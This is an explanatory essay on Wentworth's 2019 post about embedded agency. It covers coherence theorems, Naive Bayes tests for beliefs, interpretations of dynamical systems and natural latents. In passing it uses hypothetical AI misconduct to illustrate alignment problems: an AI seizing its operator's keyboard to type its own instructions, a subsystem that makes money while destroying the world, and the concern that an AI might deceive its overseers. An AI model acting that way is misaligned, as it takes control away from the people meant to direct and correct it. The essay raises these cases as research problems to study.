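# John Wentworth's "Embedded Agency: Not Just an AI Problem" and the descriptive theory of agency

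## What does the post ask, and why study the agents that already exist?

*Embedded Agency: Not Just an AI Problem* is a two-page essay by John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue what people want from them. It appeared on 27 June 2019 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. The essay is about agents, in the technical sense of things that model their surroundings and act on them to bring about some outcomes rather than others. Wentworth started with things that already exist, among them a bacterium and a financial market, and asked how anyone could work out what they believe and want. Researchers who want a mathematical theory of agency have often started instead with the agent they would like to build.

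### An agent inside its world

The term "embedded agency" in the title comes from Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the theory of alignment. Demski and Garrabrant introduce the idea with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He interacts with it only through the screen and the controller, so for him the game is a function that turns button presses into pixels. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy lives in the world she is trying to change. She isn't given a function like Alexei's, and her decisions are themselves facts about the environment. Because she is smaller than that environment, she cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. She can improve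 or harm herself, and she is made of the same stuff as everything around her.

Alexei's mathematical counterpart is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its observations so far, weights each by 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length of the program that generates it, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. AIXI itself is uncomputable, so none of the environments it considers could contain it. Unlike an embedded agent such as Emmy, AIXI has a Cartesian boundary, a fixed line between agent and environment that only defined inputs and outputs cross.

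Demski and Garrabrant sort the resulting problems into four areas, and warn that the four are heavily entangled. Decision theory concerns how an agent can compare actions when its own choice is part of the world it reasons about. If Emmy already knows that she will take a ten-dollar bill, the usual formula for the probability of an outcome if she takes the five instead, P(outcome and action)/P(action), gives 0/0. Embedded world-models concerns how an agent can model a world too big to fit inside it, so that the true description is never among its hypotheses. Robust delegation is the problem of making, or becoming, a more capable successor that still serves the original goals. Subsystem alignment is the problem of keeping an agent's parts from working against the whole. An agent that wants to save the world may set up a part of itself to make money, and that part may propose plans that make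 money and destroy the world.

### Beliefs, goals and coherence

Wentworth's essay takes the standard mathematical picture of an agent for granted. An agent that uses Bayesian reasoning revises its beliefs by multiplying the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the observation under that hypothesis, then rescaling the results so that they add up to one. Suppose a fox gives even odds that there are hens behind a hill. The wind carries a smell of hens with probability 0.8 if they are there and 0.4 if they are not, since a farm further away also keeps hens. If the fox smells hens, the products are 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the probability that there are hens behind the hill rises to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2), or two thirds.

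Suppose a trip over the hill is worth 9 to the fox if there are hens and −3 if there are none, while frogs from the stream are worth a certain 4. The expected utility of the trip is the average of its outcomes' values, each weighted by its probability. Before the fox noticed the smell, this was 0.5 × 9 − 0.5 × 3 = 3, so the fox should choose the frogs. Afterwards it is 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 3 = 5, so the fox should go over the hill. In this picture, an agent is a set of probabilities plus a utility function, which gives the worth of each outcome to the agent.

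Coherence theorems give a reason to expect real systems to resemble the fox. Imagine a trader who will pay a coin to swap an apple for a pear, another to swap the pear for a plum, and a third to swap the plum for an apple. After three trades, the trader has the same apple and three fewer coins, and the cycle can start again. A coherence theorem shows that, under certain conditions, a system that avoids such waste acts as if it maximises a utility function. Natural selection and competition put wasteful systems at a disadvantage so, the argument goes, the systems that survive should look like expected-utility maximisers. This argument depends heavily on the theorem's conditions, and markets break one of them.

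### The four cases

In the interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth told Daniel Filan that the question grew out of work in biology and finance at about the same time. Biologists describe the bacterium *E. coli* as gathering information, keeping track of its surroundings and making decisions. But their models are systems of equations for chemical concentrations, with a few feedback loops, and nothing in the equations is labeled "belief" or "goal".

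Wentworth makes this concrete with a thought experiment. Suppose that, some years from now, biologists know the function of every gene in *E. coli*, the rate of every reaction and the physics of every membrane and motor, and their simulation predicts the result of every experiment. Wentworth thought there were strong general reasons to expect that the cell's information processing approximates Bayesian reasoning using some model of its environment, and that its behaviour approximately maximises a utility function that approximates fitness in the environment where its ancestors evolved. If so, the complete physics should determine the model and the utility function, and he asked how to extract them. A professor of computational biology he had worked with replied that this was more or less the whole problem of biology.

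The economic case starts from a saying among economists that market prices give the best public estimates of the probabilities of future events. Beyond these estimates, Wentworth wanted to know the market's implicit model of how the economy works, given prices and transactions for futures, stocks, options, bonds and currencies, together with the tax code and the central bank's operations. He also asked whether market data alone could reveal participants' approximate utility functions.

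The next case is a human brain, with every connection mapped and the dynamics of every cell type known. Psychologists expect brains to approximate Bayesian reasoning and utility maximisation within some bounds. One should be able to recover from the map what the person believes and wants, as well as their ontology, meaning the set of things and variables they use to model the world. The last case is a trained generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks in which one imitates the training data and the other tries to tell the imitations from the real data. All its parameters and governing equations are known. Wentworth thought that if anything came close to the mathematical ideal of agency, a GAN would, because its training imitates the setting of decision-theoretic agents. He asked what probabilistic model the network implies, and under what conditions such a network develops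 an ontology of any complexity.

Throughout the post, Wentworth asks what further equations one must solve to obtain a system's beliefs and goals, given the equations that govern it. He offered no candidates. Simulating the system isn't enough, since three of the cases assume a perfect simulation and the beliefs are still missing. Fitting a utility function to observed behaviour isn't enough either. When a reader pointed to inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer an agent's goals from its behaviour, Wentworth replied that these methods treat the agent as a black box, whereas his question assumes that its internal workings are known. One can then ask what the system would do in circumstances that never arise, or check whether some part of it computes anything to do with, say, travelling in circles. He said the internal workings were available in all the essay's examples.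 That fits the market badly, because there he supplies only prices and transactions, which are outputs, and doesn't describe how the traders work internally.

Another reader, Richard Ngo, objected that the essay used the word "approximates" so loosely that it was misleading. Others asked what embedded agency, the subject of the title, had to do with the essay, which seemed to them to be about extracting probabilities and utility functions.

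The connection is the missing Cartesian boundary. In a model like AIXI, nobody has to look for the agent's observations, actions or beliefs, because the model's author wrote them in as separate symbols. A physical description of a bacterium has only molecules, with nothing to mark which of them make up the observation, the belief or the action, or where the cell stops and the world starts. Drawing the line at the membrane is difficult because part of the sensing apparatus sits in the membrane itself. Markets are even harder to delimit. As Wentworth remarked to Filan, many institutions hold shares for years and never trade, and somebody has to decide whether they count as part of the market. Anyone who tries to extract beliefs and goals from physics has to draw, from the outside, the distinctions that a Cartesian model assumes, and Emmy has the same difficulty from the inside.

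### Designing an agent and describing one

By September 2019 Wentworth saw more clearly how this differed from the work of most MIRI researchers on embedded agency. *Theory of Ideal Agents, or of Existing Agents?* (2019) distinguishes two uses for a theory of agency. One is to design an artificial agent that performs well in as many environments as possible and keeps its goals as it modifies itself. The other is to describe agents that already exist, and especially to explain how a thing made of atoms can want something.

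Designing agents and describing them call for different theorems. A designer needs a proof that at least one design has a given list of desirable properties. The designer asks for the strongest properties available, because it doesn't matter if other agent-like systems lack them. Someone describing agents needs a proof that every system with certain properties must have a particular internal form. Those properties can be weak, but real systems must have them.

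Logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that reaches sensible beliefs about them despite finite computing resources, shows the gap between designing agents and describing existing ones. Wentworth called it a major step forward for design, but it does little to explain a cat, which probably has no logical inductor inside it. He thought the human case was more debatable. Of Demski and Garrabrant's four areas, he considered robust delegation almost entirely a design problem. Embedded world-models matter equally to design and description, as does everything that follows from the missing boundary between agent and environment. He also thought a good outcome from AI required both a descriptive theory, to pin down what humans value, and a design theory, to keep a system aimed at those values as it copies and modifies itself.

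Describing agents covers all of them, while a designer needs to understand only one, but description is a different task from design and not just a harder version of it. In the comments on *Normative vs Descriptive Models of Agency*, a LessWrong post from early 2023, its author compares building a perfect chess program with summarising how an arbitrary program plays, which one could attempt without even knowing the rules.

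### Try the theory on something real

In October 2019 Wentworth turned the preference for description into a procedure. A researcher starts with the best current account of agency, which for now is Bayesian reasoning plus utility maximisation. They pick a real system that seems to behave like an agent and try to find its world-model and utility function. If the account fits, they have learned something about that system. If it doesn't, they work out which assumption failed and generalise the theory until it covers that system, while keeping the old answers wherever they were right.

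Wentworth had already been through the cycle once, with markets. Markets leave almost no opportunities for riskless profit, so the coherence theorems seemed to imply that a market has a utility function. He looked for one and found that in general there is none, which led him to a theory in which some agents resemble committees.

The new theory has to explain why systems that pursue goals well would have the structure it describes. Wentworth therefore ruled out prospect theory, the psychologists' account of how people weigh gains and losses, as a generalisation. It predicts human choices well, but nothing suggests that effective goal-seekers in general must weigh gains and losses the same way.

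Wentworth's main argument for working this way was that theorists who never study a real case end up manipulating symbols without knowing which direction would be progress. He added that a researcher is very likely to make progress whether the theory fits or fails. That second claim is too optimistic, because when a theory of agents fails on some system, either the theory may be flawed or the system may not be much of an agent, and the procedure has no rule for telling which. The market example works because we have independent evidence that markets are good at something relevant to the theory: people try very hard to take money from them and mostly fail. A bacterium's failure to fit the theory would be harder to interpret.

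### Human values as the same problem

Humans are the most important case for alignment. In *Humans Are Embedded Agents Too* (2019), Wentworth argued that most of the obstacles to telling an AI what people value are the same problems of embedded agency, with the human in Emmy's place. One of the people behind the original Embedded Agency series commented that they had avoided mentioning AI in most of it and had been thinking about the human parallels from early on.

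Suppose an AI learns what its operator wants from what the operator types. If a cat walks across the keyboard, the AI mistakes the result for an instruction. A filter for cat typing would also remove some odd-looking but important human input. The AI might also take over the keyboard and type its own instructions. Switching to voice recognition would only postpone these problems, because no physical object carries all of the human's output and nothing else. Making the AI uncertain about where the human's output channel is doesn't help, for the same reason.

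Drinking is a form of self-modification. People often drink to lower their inhibitions, which suggests that the sober person wanted the drunk person's decisions to count, at least for the evening. So although it seems reasonable to tell the AI to ignore decisions people make while drunk, doing so may go against what they wanted when sober. A person also has parts that disagree while sober. Someone can spend hours on a trivial computer game while wishing to be at work, and it is not obvious that either part holds the person's true values.

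Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, doubted that any of this needed a theory. Shah argued that useful AI systems will need common sense, and that common sense already handles most of these puzzles, as any human assistant shows. In Shah's view, the remaining work is to get the system to apply its common sense to our instructions and to make sure it is not deceiving us. Wentworth answered that humans know how to handle such cases but don't know how to put that knowledge into a machine. A system whose objective is whatever the keyboard outputs may recognize that a cat produced the output, but its objective gives it no reason to treat that output differently. Training a system to predict a human's approval would not help either, because the most accurate predictor would model the human at the keyboard, including their errors.

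Shah's reply made the dispute an empirical one. Shah argued that simulating the whole room takes a lot of computation and predicting what the person wants takes little, so training will probably find the policy that predicts. Shah did not claim that anyone could know this in advance, or that it would hold for arbitrarily powerful systems, and Wentworth agreed with this limited claim. Language-model assistants have since supported Shah's view in everyday cases. They usually interpret a loosely worded request as its writer meant it, and a line typed by a cat would not confuse them. The drinking example is less affected, because an assistant can understand both what the person wants when sober and what they want when drunk, and still need some principle for choosing between them.

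### Is a bacterium the right place to look?

The most direct objection to studying existing agents is that they lack the features that make advanced AI worrying. A bacterium, for example, doesn't reflect on its own design or plan changes to it. Wentworth conceded in October 2019 that a theory built only on real agents would probably be incomplete, but he replied that nobody arrives at general relativity without Newtonian gravity first, and that the later theory has to reproduce the earlier one at low speeds and energies. By this analogy, a theory of advanced agents would have to reproduce the theory of simpler ones where that theory works. But there is no guarantee that studying simple agents will lead to the advanced theory, the way the motions of the planets happened to help Einstein. The objection is also a little too strong, since people do modify themselves on purpose. Wentworth's drinkers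 are an example, though they are a long way from a program that rewrites its own code.

In 2022, Filan raised a related worry with Wentworth that a very powerful AI may resemble the ideal agent more than it resembles *E. coli*, in which case one should study the ideal. Wentworth agreed that the ideal matters as the limit that real agents approach, with humans closer to it than bacteria and bacteria closer than rocks. But he argued that mathematicians don't find the right definition of an ideal by searching through all possible theorems. They need intuitions about how agency works, and those come from real agents. When a real agent violates the mathematics of the ideal, that is a strong hint that the mathematics is wrong. This argument is persuasive for markets, which are efficient by the theory's own test and still have no utility function. It is weaker for a bacterium, which may depart from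 the ideal just because such a small organism has limited abilities.

There may also be no tidy theory to find. *Boundedly rational agents*, a reference article on the standard picture, notes that an agent with limited computing power cannot evaluate every possible action, and so cannot maximise expected utility except in very simple cases. Every real agent has this limit. Some theorists hold that expected utility serves well enough for ideal agents, that bounded ones will need a patchwork of models for different purposes, and that the elegant unifications of physics are no reason to expect the same elsewhere. Their opponents reply that anomalies in one theory usually mean a better one exists, and that a proper theory of bounded agents should become the theory of unbounded ones as the bound is removed. That last requirement is sound, but it doesn't show that a unified theory exists. The two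 camps start from different priors, and only an actual theory, or a long run of failures to produce one, would change either camp's view much.

Filan also asked why Wentworth focused on agency when the practical concern is intelligence. Wentworth answered that "agency" names a cluster of ideas, including optimisation and world-models, which have to be worked out together. He compared this to Newton, who needed force, mass and acceleration at once and could tell they were the right concepts because they fitted into one law. The word is still contentious. A commenter on *Normative vs Descriptive Models of Agency* who favoured the descriptive side preferred the term "intelligent systems", arguing that large pretrained models are not well described as agents.

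That post shows that the division of 2019 had widened by early 2023. It treats normative (design) work and descriptive work as increasingly separate literatures with separate hopes. The boldest normative hope was to understand ideal agency well enough to build a safe AI by hand from first principles, but it had faded because ordinary machine learning was advancing too fast. The boldest descriptive hope is the one in Wentworth's essay, to take the weights of a network, or a cellular model of a squirrel, and identify its goals and world-model, if it has any. Researchers could then check whether an AI's goals were acceptable and perhaps alter them. The post lists five subproblems for the descriptive side, four of which roughly match Demski and Garrabrant's areas. The fifth, deciding which parts of the world contain agents at all and how exact a model of them can be, has no normative counterpart.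 Wentworth's own programme has changed little. *The Plan* (2025), his annual statement of it, still begins with clearing up confusions about agency and abstraction, so that researchers can reliably read an AI's internal concepts and find among them a good target for it to pursue.

Ngo, who had complained about "approximates" in 2019, has moved towards the view in the essay's title. Since leaving OpenAI, Ngo has written that "the principles of agency are scale-free", and that evidence from economics, sociology and politics can therefore improve technical work on alignment. Scale-free means that one theory would hold for the parts of a mind, a person, a company and a country. Ngo still thinks expected-utility maximisation handles conflict inside an agent badly, and wants a theory in which agents are coalitions of smaller agents. A critic of the idea grants that selection may explain some of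 the pattern across scales. Ants in a colony, for example, mostly cooperate because they live or die together. But that kind of selection does not explain how millions of unrelated humans come to build a country and start a space programme. The critic thinks explaining this requires a further account of how minds above a certain level of intelligence extend their values beyond the group that shaped them.

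## How could beliefs be read off a physical system?

### Looking inside the black box

In the comments on Wentworth's *Embedded Agency* essay, Richard Ngo supported the complaint about the word "approximates" with two examples. Ngo thought nobody should describe a simple robot programmed to shoot at anything blue as maximising a utility function, and would not call a single neuron's processing Bayesian reasoning, even approximately. If the essay's descriptions are loose enough to cover the robot and the neuron, we learn little from the fact that they also cover a bacterium.

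Ngo had set out the underlying argument a few months earlier, in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). A utility function can rank whole histories of the world, so for any behaviour there is a utility function that makes it coherent. Suppose a traveller pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. This looks as wasteful as paying three coins to end up with the same apple, but it is coherent if the traveller's utility function ranks this round trip above everything else. Requiring utility to depend only on the state of the world at a given moment would exclude reasonable goals, such as writing a book that someone reads every year for a thousand years. It would also fail to show that the traveller is incoherent, because the traveller comes home older and with new memories, and so is never in quite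 the same state twice.

Wentworth proposed opening the black box to see whether the traveller's decisions depend on anything that represents round trips. Inverse reinforcement learning works from behaviour without looking inside the system. It usually takes the environment as known and looks for a reward function that would make sense of the observed behaviour, and there are usually many. Wentworth's question is harder because the system's model of its environment is also unknown, but easier because the mechanism is visible. He didn't explain in his reply what to look for in the mechanism.

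### An equation for one kind of model

Within a few months, Wentworth had a test for a very simple case, the Naive Bayes model. In this model, one hidden variable θ, such as whether an earthquake is happening, influences several observations x₁, x₂ and so on. The observations are independent given θ, so a false alarm from one sensor doesn't make a false alarm from another more likely.

Suppose three sensors each fire with probability 0.8 during a quake and 0.1 otherwise, and the prior odds of a quake are 1 to 99. Each sensor that fires multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.1 = 8, and each silent one by 0.2/0.9, or about 0.222. If two sensors fire and one is silent, the odds become 1/99 × 8 × 8 × 0.222, or about 0.144, and the probability of a quake is 0.144/1.144, about 12.6%. Taking natural logarithms turns the multiplication into addition: −4.60 + 2.08 + 2.08 − 1.50 = −1.94.

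A seismologist who knows no statistics could use a points system. Each sensor scores 2.08 when it fires and −1.50 when it is silent, and the seismologist adds up the scores. Adding them is a Naive Bayes calculation, even if the seismologist doesn't know it and the sensors aren't really independent.

Wentworth's test generalises this. A system takes in data x and computes some f(x). If f(x) encodes a belief about θ, there must be a function G that decodes it into log odds, and for every possible x,

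G(f(x)) = c + g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + …

Here c is the log of the prior odds, and each gᵢ(xᵢ) is the log of the ratio of xᵢ's probability if θ is true to its probability if θ is false. We know f and must solve for G, c and the gᵢ. When θ has more than two possible values, an equation of this form must hold for each of them. If there is a solution, the system contains a Naive Bayes model, and the solution gives the model's prior and the reliability it assigns to each input. This is a first candidate for the equations Wentworth asked for in the essay.

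The test can fail. Take a system that computes the exclusive-or of two binary inputs, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. The equation has to hold for all four combinations:

- G(0) = c + g₁(0) + g₂(0)
- G(0) = c + g₁(1) + g₂(1)
- G(1) = c + g₁(0) + g₂(1)
- G(1) = c + g₁(1) + g₂(0)

Adding the two equations for G(0) gives the same right-hand side as adding the two for G(1). So G(0) = G(1), and the decoded belief is the same whatever the inputs are.

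An alarm that sounds when at least two of the three sensors fire also fails the test. It gives the same output when no sensor fires as when any one fires alone, so each gᵢ must be constant. But the alarm may work by adding up the seismologist's scores and comparing the total with a threshold. The total then passes the test even though the output fails, which is a good reason to examine the alarm's internal workings.

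Looking inside still leaves more than one possible reading of the seismologist's beliefs. The seismologist's total is equally compatible with even prior odds, in which case two firing sensors mean a 93% chance of a quake instead of 12.6%. Doubling every term in the equation also gives a solution, in which each sensor fires in 95% of quakes and 1.5% of the time otherwise. Choosing between these readings would require knowing what the seismologist does with the total, such as how high it must be before they evacuate the town.

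A commenter pointed out that constant functions solve the equation for any system. Wentworth agreed that a further assumption was needed to rule them out, but wasn't sure which. The standard mathematical treatment requires the functions to be monotonic, meaning they only rise or only fall, and he thought mathematicians had chosen that requirement mostly for convenience.

Another objection was that the test takes the inputs as given, so it isn't embedded in Demski and Garrabrant's sense. Wentworth answered that one can test any chunk of a large computation for such a model without first drawing a boundary around an agent. This is true, but a large computation has very many chunks, each with many possible inputs, so some would pass by accident, especially since Wentworth also wanted to count systems that satisfy the equation only approximately.

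### When does a physical state count as a belief?

Naive Bayes has a single hidden variable that never changes. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) gives a definition that also covers systems receiving a stream of inputs from a changing world. A machine here is a set of physical states, a set of inputs and a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the present state and input. To interpret the machine as a reasoner, someone has to supply a model of how a hidden variable changes and produces inputs, and a map that assigns each physical state a probability distribution over that variable. For a deterministic machine, the interpretation is consistent if, whenever an input moves the machine to a new state, the distribution assigned to that state is the old distribution updated on that input by Bayes' rule.

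One of their machines stores only the number of heads minus the number of tails in a series of coin flips. We can interpret it as weighing two hypotheses, that the coin lands heads 60% of the time or 40% of the time, starting from even odds. Each head multiplies the odds by 1.5 and each tail divides them by 1.5. If the machine has counted three more heads than tails, the odds are 1.5³ = 3.375, which is a 77% probability that the coin favours heads. But the hypotheses could just as well be 80% and 20%. Then each head multiplies the odds by 4, and the same count gives a probability of 98%. Both interpretations are exactly consistent, and no measurement of the machine would distinguish between them.

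This limits Wentworth's reply to Ngo, since nothing about the coin-counter is hidden. Virgo and colleagues leave open whether wider context could decide, such as what the designer intended or what evolution selected for. Their definition also allows a machine to be consistently wrong, because it refers only to the machine's internal dynamics, not to the world that produces its inputs.

The definition is too strict for some systems. Every machine has a trivial interpretation, but a machine with finitely many states can have a non-trivial one only if some changes of state are impossible under some inputs. Real cells are noisy, and almost any change of state probably has some tiny chance of happening, so under the exact definition they would have only trivial interpretations. The 2021 paper anticipates approximate versions of the definition but doesn't give one.

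Later work extended the idea from beliefs to goals. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, consider tasks in which an agent sees only part of its situation. A system counts as solving such a task if its states have a consistent interpretation as beliefs about the hidden part and its actions are the best given those beliefs. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) connects these interpretations with control theory, which has its own notion of a controller containing a model.

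Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, replace probabilities with sets of possibilities. Suppose a thermostat keeps a room between 19 and 25 degrees, switching the heater off when the room warms to 22 and on when it cools to 21. An observer can interpret "on" as the belief that the room is between 19 and 22 degrees, and "off" as the belief that it is between 21 and 25. They prove that an observer can always interpret a system in a similar way if it keeps itself or its surroundings within the required bounds. This includes a doorstop, which has only one state and therefore only one belief, which never changes. The observer still has to choose where the system ends, what it is trying to do and how it is doing it.

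In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) again consider only behaviour and prove a version of Ngo's point. Every deterministic system is the unique best solution to some task, because one can invent an environment in which any departure from the system's behaviour means permanent failure. Their framework does not yet provide a way to judge one attribution of beliefs and goals better than another, but they suspect that limits on memory and other resources will help.

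McGregor and colleagues also show how an outside observer can confuse an agent's beliefs with its goals. Suppose an agent needs to succeed only once and cannot tell whether it already has. It should act as if it has not, because its actions matter only in that case. An observer may then conclude that the agent believes it has failed so far, even if it has very probably succeeded.

### Is there a fact about what a bacterium believes?

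The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting something by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. In October 2019, a reader used the idea to object to Wentworth's programme. The reader argued that *E. coli* can be described as an agent in several ways, each useful for some purposes and possibly none best overall, so the cell has no single set of wants or single ontology. The reader added that people are also predictable at several levels. A model of a person and a model of that person together with their phone may both predict surprisingly well, and simply choosing the one that predicts best seemed to the reader to be the wrong way to find out what the person wants.

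jbkjr (2021), in *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, concluded that no observer-independent fact settles whether a system is an agent. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* applies this even to our own beliefs and desires, which on its account come from parts of the mind taking the stance towards other parts. Hallgren (2026), in *taxonomy of agents*, similarly treats the attribution of agency as a kind of compression, chosen because it predicts well in a given context.

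Some attributions are still better than others. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) points out that, on Dennett's criterion, if it is useful to describe a system as an agent, that is good evidence that it is one. Virgo and colleagues hold that the observer chooses the interpretation, but that the patterns in the system that make it possible are real. For example, an exclusive-or gate has no non-trivial Naive Bayes interpretation for any observer to choose. The hard cases are systems like the coin-counter, which have several good interpretations.

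Wentworth thought there would be far fewer of these than the reader feared, because most levels of description leave out information needed to predict their own variables. His example of one that works was the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of a fluid without tracking its molecules. Suppose the fluid is divided into small cells, and only the average density and momentum in each are recorded. Under the right conditions, these averages and the general properties of the fluid are enough to predict the same averages a moment later. If the description also includes how lopsided the distribution of molecular speeds is, predicting that may require further statistics, which may require still more. If it leaves out the density and momentum of some cells, the predictions for the others fail. Wentworth expected to find a similarly self-contained description of human beings that includes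 their wants, with few other such descriptions close to it.

The fluid shows that physics can give us reason to prefer one description to similar ones, but not that this holds for descriptions in terms of wants. For people to be like the fluid, a person's beliefs and wants, together with what they see, would have to be roughly enough to predict their beliefs and wants a moment later. Hunger, tiredness and alcohol interfere with such predictions.

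### From street maps to natural latents

In another 2019 post, *Embedded Agency via Abstraction*, Wentworth claimed that most of the problems of embedded agency reduce to problems of abstraction. By abstraction he meant throwing away information while keeping enough to predict some things reliably. A street map of New York leaves out the potholes and water mains but still gives the distance from Times Square to the Met. Any model that fits inside the world it describes has to leave things out. A theory of abstraction should therefore explain which questions a given map can answer, how to translate between maps, and how to make the smallest map that answers a given set of questions. It would also need algorithms for recognising map-makers inside the territory, which would apply to the bacterium.

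Some maps change what they describe. If Google's traffic map shows a quiet road, drivers fill it and the map becomes wrong. Wentworth suggested such a map could do best by recommending one of a few good routes at random, and he hoped a theory of ordinary maps would lead naturally to a theory of maps like this. A commenter was less sure, because self-reference may affect what kind of thing a belief is, and ordinary probability may not be the right form for beliefs. Wentworth agreed that this was the right problem to worry about but was more confident that the answer would look like probability.

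The programme's main mathematical result so far, in *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025), does not address self-reference. It concerns two Bayesian agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain what they see with different hidden variables, or latents. Bob can use any latent that accounts for everything that connects X₁ with X₂. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent will be a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of his could work out the value of hers.

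She has this guarantee if and only if her latent meets two conditions. The first, mediation, is that X₁ and X₂ are independent given the latent. The second, redundancy, is that X₁ alone determines the latent, and so does X₂ alone. A latent that meets both conditions is called a natural latent. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is approximately a natural latent. We can work out the temperature from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once we know it, learning the details of one chunk gives us almost no information about the details of another some distance away.

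The earthquake meets the mediation condition, since the sensors are independent given whether there is a quake. It fails redundancy badly, because a single firing sensor raises the probability of a quake to only about 7.5%. But with two groups of a hundred such sensors, either group alone would be almost enough to determine whether there was a quake, and the quake would be very close to a natural latent over the two groups.

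If Alice's latent is redundant, X₁ and X₂ each determine it, so it is information they share. Bob's latent must contain all the information they share, so it determines Alice's. For the converse, Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, or X₂, since each trivially accounts for the connection between the two. Alice's latent can be a function of Bob's in both cases only if X₁ and X₂ each determine it, so it must be redundant.

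If Alice and Bob both use natural latents, each latent determines the other, so the two carry the same information. The interpretations of the coin-counter were not unique in this way. The theorem also allows for small errors. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of flipping a coin of unknown bias a thousand times, recording whether heads or tails came up more often, and then repeating the process with the same coin. Either batch predicts the other's result to within 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average, so the theorem guarantees that the bias predicts the result to within about 0.12 bits.

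The guarantee holds only if a natural latent exists, which isn't always the case, and if Alice and Bob agree both on their predictions about X₁ and X₂ and on how to divide the world into those parts. A biologist and a bacterium, for example, would hardly make the same predictions about a drop of water. The theorem also doesn't show that a given cell or network represents any of the variables that would explain the world.

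Wentworth and Lorell have only an informal argument for that step. A natural latent is the smallest variable that accounts for the connection between X₁ and X₂, so a system that can pass along only a little information should tend to carry it. It is also the largest variable that X₁ and X₂ each determine, so a system that must not depend on any single input should tend to track it. Wentworth had said on Filan's podcast AXRP in 2022 that one must define the structure of the world separately from a system's internal organisation. Otherwise, the claim that selection makes the organisation reflect the structure would be trivial.

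### What remains unsolved

*The Plan* describes natural latents as arguably the only rigorous foothold on natural abstraction so far, and divides the remaining work in two. The "territory-first" side studies physical systems. In a gas, for example, collisions amplify any uncertainty about the molecules until only conserved quantities such as energy help anyone predict its behavior. The existing mathematics identifies what information a high-level description should contain, but Wentworth does not yet know what form that information should take, how to find the laws that relate the high-level variables, or how to fill in realistic low-level detail from a high-level summary. He also wants to know why technical diagrams, from circuits to dependency graphs, so often consist of boxes joined by lines.

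The "mind-first" side starts from neural networks of different designs, trained on data from the physical world, and the aim is to find what they represent in common. The central question is how structure in the environment ends up inside a network. Wentworth has some tools that may help but no answer, and describes this side as much more open than the other. This side is also closest to the 2019 essay, in which he started with a system's internals and asked what they represent.

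One commenter on *The Plan* compared Wentworth to the Aristotelians whom Francis Bacon criticised for jumping from a few examples to a general theory. The commenter thought that natural latents lumped together very different things, such as a particular solid object and the category "tree", and recommended studying many words in detail before generalising. Another commenter agreed, describing the cases as extreme toy examples and comparing the search for a formula for good concepts to looking for one for a strong economy. The first commenter also suspected that concepts like love and humour depend on how human minds are built, and that an AI built differently would not find them natural.

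The charge of generalising too fast applies to the hope that most useful concepts, including people's wants, will turn out to be natural latents, but not to the theorem, which holds regardless of the examples chosen. The 2025 paper's main examples are a gas, a die and a coin, and in each case people already knew the right summary.

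## Do bacteria and neural networks reason as the post assumes?

Wentworth expected *E. coli* to approximate Bayesian reasoning and utility maximisation. His essay includes no measurements of bacteria. He relied on what he called "outside-view reasons", meaning reasons based on the general kind of thing a bacterium is, such as natural selection's pressure against waste. A good deal of work since 2019 bears on whether his expectation is right, both in *E. coli* and in neural networks.

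### What selection would have to prove

Two years after the essay, Wentworth tried to find stronger support for the expectation in *Selection Theorems* (2021). A selection theorem is a result about which internal structures natural selection, training or economic competition will favour across a broad class of environments. Wentworth called an agent's internal structure its "type signature", a term borrowed from programming. It covers the agent's parts, what passes between them and the environment, and how they relate to what the agent is physically made of.

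Coherence theorems describe an agent's parts as a utility function and a probability distribution. They treat its inputs as given, since the agent interacts with its environment only through bets that somebody has already specified. They show only that the physical system behaves as if it had those parts, so a bacterium could satisfy a coherence theorem perfectly and still contain nothing a biologist could identify as a belief. *Selection Theorems* leaves open whether agent-like behaviour implies an agent-like internal architecture, and the essay's argument depends on the answer being at least roughly yes.

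Selection may also fail to produce a better strategy even when one exists. Most of these theorems show only that for any strategy of the wrong form, some other strategy does better. Wentworth adds that we should expect selection to favour the other one, all else equal. But all else is rarely equal in a cell, where the better strategy may need more protein or energy, or a mutation that never occurs.

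DragonGod, a forum member, reviewed *Selection Theorems* enthusiastically but complained that coherence theorems assume preferences that never change, don't depend on how the agent got where it is, and rank every pair of options. Neither humans nor markets fit this description. DragonGod also doubted that future theorems should be about agents at all, because a language model trained only to predict text is powerful without being much of an agent. Wentworth noted that animals that stay in one place don't usually develop brains, and wondered whether this observation could be the starting point for a general theorem about agents.

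### How *E. coli* climbs a gradient

When Filan asked what information a single cell could be processing, Wentworth gave the example of chemotaxis, the way bacteria swim towards food. If someone drops a sugar cube into a pool, the concentration of sugar falls off with distance from the cube, and *E. coli* tries to swim up the gradient. Because the cell is so small, its measurements of the gradient are extremely noisy. Wentworth inferred that it must track the gradient pretty well over time to know whether it is going up or down.

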